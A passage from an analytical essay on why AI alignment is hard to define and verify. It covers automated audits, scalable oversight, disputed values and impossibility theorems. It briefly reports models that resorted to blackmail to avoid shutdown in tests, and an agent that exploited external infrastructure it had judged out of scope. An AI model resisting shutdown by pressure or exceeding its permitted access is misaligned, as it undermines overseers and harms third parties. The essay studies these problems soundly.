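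His evidence is that alignment improved during 2025 on Anthropic's best available measure, automated audits in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. In tests, some models had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added training material aimed at "agentic misalignment", such behaviour fell to almost zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

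This is good evidence that developers can correct failures they know how to look for. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and says that alignment is "on easy mode" while people can still read the models' work. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, takes a similarly favourable view of current models. That view is consistent with its title, because a model can behave well now without anyone knowing how to align a much more capable one.

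Leike suggests compensating for poor research judgement by letting models try many ideas, selecting the interesting findings and asking the models to replicate them many times. Replication would catch results that arose by chance, but not a mistaken interpretation if every replication relied on the same assumption.

Leike's smaller target also requires a safety assessment, since people have to decide whether they can trust the automated researcher. He would need to show that a good score in automated audits predicts good behaviour on some independent measure, including when models suspect they are being tested. He would also need to show that reviewers can keep up with the AI's research output and still catch important errors. A hundred people who each review one paper a week can cover 5,200 papers a year. If copies of a human-level researcher write 50,000 a year, the reviewers may be able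 to understand each paper but won't have time to read most of them.

### Experts as an answer key

Part of this disagreement can be tested by experiment, because a task that one person finds hard to supervise may be easy for another. Bowkis and colleagues call these "relative" hard-to-supervise tasks. The physics student who grouped momentum problems under "conservation of energy" could not have reliably checked another student's grouping, but a professor, who knows more physics, could have checked the same grouping.

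Researchers can use the expert's verdict as the correct answer and measure how well non-experts do with different kinds of AI help. Suppose non-experts judge 55% of research claims correctly by themselves and 76% with help, while experts judge 90% correctly. The help has closed (76 − 55)/(90 − 55), or 60%, of the gap. If non-experts become more confident without becoming more accurate, the help has made matters worse.

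A single experiment of this kind measures the gap between two groups of people, and the gap between people and a superhuman researcher may be much wider. Researchers could learn more by repeating it with undergraduates, doctoral students and specialists in neighbouring fields, to see how quickly the benefit shrinks as the gap grows. They would still have to extrapolate to a superhuman researcher. The experts might also be wrong, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using completed research projects, where later results provide an answer independent of anyone's opinion. Those results must be too recent for the model to have seen them in training.

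### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge the research they want, they could train an AI on a task they can judge and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer could instead train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easier to check. The AI might come to understand what makes models honest, but it might only learn how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, predicting their results better won't help much.

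Some people expect that training models on a growing range of tasks with checkable answers will eventually produce good judgement on the rest. Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues don't regard this as evidence that skills will transfer to tasks on which human judgement fails. Although good writing has no definite test, people can usually recognize it, so developers can train for it fairly directly.

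Carlsmith considers the more direct approach of training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, whom he calls Bob. If the AI acts as Bob would even on questions whose answers nobody can check, people could trust it about as much as they trust Bob. It isn't clear that the imitation would extend to those questions, or that Bob has written enough for the AI to learn from.

Some transfer will happen by luck, so examples of successful transfer are not enough to support either approach. Supporters would need to predict which training tasks will improve judgement on which other tasks, then test those predictions where experts or later results supply the answers. If they could also predict when transfer will fail, there would be some reason to trust their predictions where nobody has the answers.

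### Dividing a judgement into parts

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many of them divide a difficult question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until they reach a single step that the claim depends on, and a person judges only that step. This could work very well for a mathematical proof, because one invalid step is enough to reject the proof.

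It is less clear how well the method works for other questions. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the research were divided into parts and the workers could hear AIs debate it. Some parts of a safety assessment will also remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to Agent N+1. The method still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than they would the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

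People can also judge every part of a problem correctly and still combine the parts wrongly. In the example of the ten studies, a person could check each one and correctly conclude that it favours "safe" by about 3 to 1. No single study contains a mistake for a debater to point out, but multiplying the odds gives a badly wrong answer because all ten share an assumption. A good debater might raise this, and the human judge would then have to decide how much it matters. Experiments could measure whether debaters reliably make the right objection and whether people know how much weight to give it. Researchers could build shared assumptions into a set of studies, give the studies to non-experts with and without the help of a debate, and see which group's estimates are closer to the correct odds.

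Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of studies that people have to combine. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of a large collection of papers. To score them, a second agent would read only the new pieces and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to track. But the score measures only how well the new research represents the old papers, so an agent could score very well even if the thousand papers it condensed all made the same false assumption.

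## Disputed values and impossibility results

An assessor checking whether Agent N+1 is scheming knows what she is looking for. To judge whether it is aligned, she also has to say what it should be aligned to, and people disagree about that. A stronger AI researcher might be unable to settle this disagreement, however much it knows. Several recent papers also claim to prove that nobody can verify alignment in general, and if they are right, a stronger researcher couldn't do it either.

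### Aligned to what?

By Reitman's definition, a problem is well-defined for a community only if its members agree on what the problem's terms refer to. "Make the next model aligned" might meet this condition within a company's safety team, if everyone there takes "aligned" to mean that the model follows the company's written guidelines, but it wouldn't among the public. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man who has been trying to give up smoking asks an AI assistant to order 200 cartons of cigarettes when he meant 200 cigarettes, which is one carton. An assistant aligned with his instructions would order 200 cartons, one aligned with his intentions would order one carton, and one aligned with his interests might order none.

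| The assistant aligns with his | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Order 200 cartons |
| Intentions | Order one carton |
| Revealed preferences | Order one carton every week, since that is what he usually buys |
| Ideal preferences | Ask whether he still wants to quit, as he would if he thought it over |
| Interests | Suggest nicotine patches instead |
| Values | Respect his freedom or protect his health, depending on which he thinks matters more |

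A more capable assistant could predict the man's habits and second thoughts much better, and so follow any row of the table more skilfully. But it could not use any prediction about him to determine which row to follow.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how to apply them in a particular case. If a widow asks whether her husband suffered before he died, for example, honesty and kindness may call for different answers. Razeghi cites studies of data in which people choose between two answers from a model. In a substantial portion of cases, the principles conflict or favour neither answer, so the person choosing has to interpret them. A deployed model also interprets the principles when it writes its own answers, so an auditor who looks only at a fixed collection of other answers can miss those interpretations.

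Rittel and Webber gave two reasons for thinking that planners can't state a final test for a social policy. The effects of a plan keep spreading for years, so the results are never all in, and planners stop work because they run out of time, money or patience. People also judge the results by different interests and values. In a pluralistic society, they wrote, "there is nothing like the indisputable public good".

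A more powerful solver might overcome the difficulty about effects. In *Design, Science and Wicked Problems* (2013), Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argue that scientists face wicked problems too, and that much of the wickedness comes from the limits of finite agents dealing with complex systems. If they are right, wickedness depends partly on the solver, like the other kinds of structure Simon discussed.

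Suppose a planner can predict every effect of a new motorway for a century. She knows that it will save 20,000 commuters ten minutes a day and force 300 families out of their homes. The commuters and the families still want different things, and she can't determine whose wishes should prevail by forecasting further ahead. Goel's point that even the most skilled architect's clients can change their minds applies here too.

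Better forecasts could still narrow the dispute. Some of the families may object because they doubt the road will reduce traffic, and good evidence might change their minds. Perhaps everyone would agree if they knew all the facts and reasoned well, but nobody has shown this, and a planner can't assume it while the families still object.

### A target that moves

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of finding out what people want and keeping up as it changes. More capable AI would probably help a lot with finding out what people want, but it could make keeping up harder, because AI systems influence the people whose values they are supposed to follow. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

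Suppose 40% of people approve of AI systems making medical decisions without a doctor, and after ten years of using such systems 70% do. A system whose behavior never changed has gone from failing a majority test to passing it. People may have learned that its decisions were good, or they may just have got used to it. The system may even have persuaded them to approve. The approval figures alone don't show which of these happened, and a more persuasive system could more easily gain approval through persuasion.

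One response is to fix the target in advance. Großmann favours this for judging whether a system was aligned, because otherwise people can call any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards. He imagines an AI in 2000 that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging only by outcomes would have to call that AI misaligned, even if it did just what people wanted at the time. He compares his approach to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known when they took it.

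Keeping a target fixed for too long is also a problem, because it preserves views that people may come to reject. Großmann mentions how much opinions about gender and sexuality have changed within a few decades. Someone therefore has to decide when to revise the target, and whether to count a change in opinion that AI helped to cause. Knowing more about how opinions change would help them decide, but it wouldn't settle either question.

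### A fair process in place of agreed values

People who can't agree on values might still agree on a way of choosing principles. Gabriel argued in 2020 that theorists' central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think that "follow human intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when an AI affects several parties. For example, an assistant that helps a landlord write to his tenant could do exactly what the landlord intends and still treat the tenant badly. In the abstract of a January 2025 Oxford talk with the same title, Gabriel says that AI should align with the principles that fair processes produce, and that these principles can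 take account of differences in context.

This gives the problem something like a criterion, but people also have to choose the process. Suppose 100 people rank three ways an assistant could respond to an adult who asks how to fast for two weeks.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Refuse |
| 35 | Refuse | Answer with warnings | Answer fully |
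| 25 | Answer with warnings | Refuse | Answer fully |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the assistant will answer fully. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and the other two go to a run-off, refusing wins by 60 to 40. If the winner has to beat each alternative head to head, answering with warnings wins, by 60 to 40 against a full answer and 65 to 35 against refusing. An AI can work out all three results instantly, but they don't determine which rule is fair.

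Großmann raises this objection in general terms, writing that Gabriel and Keeling move the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier. People who will never agree about fasting often accept the same voting rule, especially if they choose it before they know which side it will favour. Their acceptance of a fair process can then give the problem real structure. An AI could explain the options to them but couldn't accept one on their behalf.

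Reaching agreement also takes communication, which more computing power doesn't replace. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models N agents, some of them human, who have to agree approximately on M objectives. In the hardest cases, they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the largest difference they will tolerate. Take 1,000 agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01. If we use logarithms to base 2 and set the unknown constant to 1, that comes to about 6.6 billion bits, or 6.6 million for each agent. A person who gave one yes-or-no answer every ten seconds would need about two years, without sleeping, to supply that many.

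Nayebi also proves that rational agents in this model can always reach agreement eventually, so the formula describes how difficult agreement is, not whether it is possible. The agents disagree because they have different information and prior beliefs, and they converge by exchanging messages. But people who understand each other perfectly and want different things may never converge. Nayebi recommends settling on a small list of values, which would reduce M, though people would first have to agree on the list.

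### Did language models specify human values?

One part of this problem may already have become better structured. For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that human values would be hard to put into a form a machine could use, and they illustrated this with requests that leave almost every constraint open. In a parable by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. His colleague Nate Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron.

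Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 is evidence that this problem is easier than MIRI thought. He separates two tasks: specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person does, and getting an AI to care about that function. GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly and generally does what people mean, so developers might soon be able to use a model's judgements of outcomes as the function. Barnett considers it important that the model gives these judgements openly, since an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

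In the discussion that followed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping its preferences. The complexity of human values makes this harder because those preferences have to capture more detail.

One participant suggested that Barnett's best answer was that a short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good", can now point to all this detail. A critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would do much for alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context for its decisions, whereas a language model built into the system could share its reasoning.

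Another commenter explained why an AI's wants might be harder to train than its predictions. False beliefs about psychology will cause mistakes, which training can correct, but an AI with accurate beliefs and the wrong goals needn't do worse at anything. Someone replied that developers decide what training penalizes, so they can penalize bad behaviour as well as false statements. This works for behaviour they can recognize. But an AI that wants something else and behaves well because it expects to benefit will get the same rewards as one that wants what its developers want.

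The participants mostly agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about whether a model that can state human judgements makes it much easier to build a system that acts on them.

In a review a year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view, which he restated as a claim about behaviour. He wrote that many writers on AI safety around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a badly specified goal literally, whereas language models usually do what the user intended. Another reviewer thought that the whole community had changed its mind. In that reviewer's account, the community believed in 2007 that nobody could safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient format, but by 2023 a language model could do it.

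A more recent case shows that a model can state a judgement without acting on it. Großmann quotes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that exploiting external infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were exploiting such infrastructure, and concluded that they should continue. The agent's notes clearly illustrate Yudkowsky's distinction, but they don't refute Barnett's claim about what models usually do, and Barnett never said that understanding guarantees good behaviour.

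I think language models changed the class of one problem, which is roughly testing whether ordinary people would find an outcome acceptable. We can now ask a model instead of trying to write a definition. Because this test is learned, it may fail on outcomes unlike any that people have written about, much as the reward models of Gao and colleagues failed when the search went too far. The test also can't resolve a real disagreement. If 52% of people would approve of an outcome and 48% wouldn't, even the most accurate model can only predict that split.

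Barnett sets the standard at the judgement of an average person. Yudkowsky has also described a more ambitious standard, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Barnett treats this as an ideal, not the minimum for survival. Anyone who thinks a very powerful AI would need to meet that ideal will regard the problem as still open, because we can't ask these hypothetical better-informed people whether a model has described their wishes correctly.

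### What the theorems rule out

Even if people agreed on a precise criterion, they would still have to find out whether a given AI system meets it, and no general procedure can do this for every program. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which covers any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

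A special case shows why. Suppose there were a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print a certain dangerous recipe. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the recipe. The new program would print the recipe exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist. Computer scientists call such a question "undecidable".

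In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies an alignment function. They conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of adding it to an arbitrary model afterwards. They also want every model to stop after a finite number of steps.

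This conclusion makes sense because the theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. We can still verify particular ones. For example, anyone can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print the recipe. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people accept because they can prove that it puts every possible list in order. Undecidability doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question about a single system, because either a short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, although we may not know which.

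*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any formal framework adequate for reasoning about a sufficiently general AI will leave some truths unprovable, including some about safety. So a system could be safe without our being able to prove it. A cautious developer could respond by deploying only systems with a proof of safety, if she could build useful ones.

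Agarwal acknowledges that, strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. In principle, someone could test every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. For these systems, Agarwal relies instead on the result that verifying neural networks is NP-hard.

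Many neural networks contain units that either pass on a signal or output zero. With 30 such units, there are up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of active and inactive units. With 300, there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To prove that the network never misbehaves, a checker may have to rule out every combination. This problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that a fast method for all cases of it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have none so far. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness, too, is a claim about the worst cases, and in practice a checker can sometimes rule out a vast number of combinations at once.

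### A choice of guarantees

Agarwal combines the hardness results with a limit on testing. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Under Agarwal's assumptions, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

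| What the procedure gives up | Example |
|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which can take exponentially long even on networks with bounded inputs |
| Completeness | Tools such as α-β-CROWN, which certify behaviour over a limited range of inputs |
| Soundness | A procedure that declares every system aligned |

For a dangerous system, completeness is the obvious property to give up, because rejecting some safe systems is a serious drawback but certifying an unsafe one could be much worse.

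A toy system illustrates the limit on testing. It receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. Agarwal calls it aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on numbers between those two, so someone who never tests a number in that range can't tell them apart. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject aligned systems whose thresholds span a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine tests.

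But we know where the boundary is in this example. A tester who tries 0.05 gets a 1 if the threshold is below 0.05 and a 0 otherwise, so one test gives the right verdict unless the threshold is exactly 0.05. Someone who can read the threshold doesn't need to test anything. The limit therefore applies to people who judge a system only by its behaviour and don't know which inputs matter. People who test language models today are in roughly this position, but verification need not always be limited in this way. Proofs about sorting algorithms, for example, cover infinitely many lists because they use the algorithm itself.

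Testing can also give weaker guarantees. Suppose testers draw a million requests at random from those that users send, and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3 in a million. So the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, as long as later requests are similar. Großmann points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At that rate, a billion requests would still produce about 3,000 failures.

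*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a much stronger claim, presenting five lines of proof as "an airtight case" that alignment is impossible, even for people who will accept a small error. Hardness results can't support a conclusion this broad. Even if no procedure can verify every system, someone might still build an aligned one, or even one designed to be verifiable. Großmann, who also calls alignment unsolvable, more cautiously describes the hardness results as worst cases and accepts that people can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions.

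### Impossible and impracticable

Simon said explicitly that his argument about theorem proving did not rely on undecidability. He described practical limits, which change when a solver gets a faster computer or learns a better method. Rice's theorem, by contrast, applies equally to a laptop and to a superintelligence that runs on computers.

NP-hardness falls between the two. If most computer scientists are right, the worst-case growth in work affects every solver, but a stronger solver can handle larger cases before running out of time. The gain from speed alone is small. If every extra unit in a network doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more units, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A better idea could help far more. An AI researcher would avoid the worst cases altogether if it designed a capable system with a simple safety proof, which none of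 these theorems rules out.

Nobody yet knows how to produce such a proof for a system as capable as today's language models, and it would cover only the property that someone had written down. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann points out that its guarantees depend on the specification and on the accuracy of the world model. If an assistant were proven always to follow instructions, the man who asked for 200 cartons of cigarettes but wanted one would still get 200.
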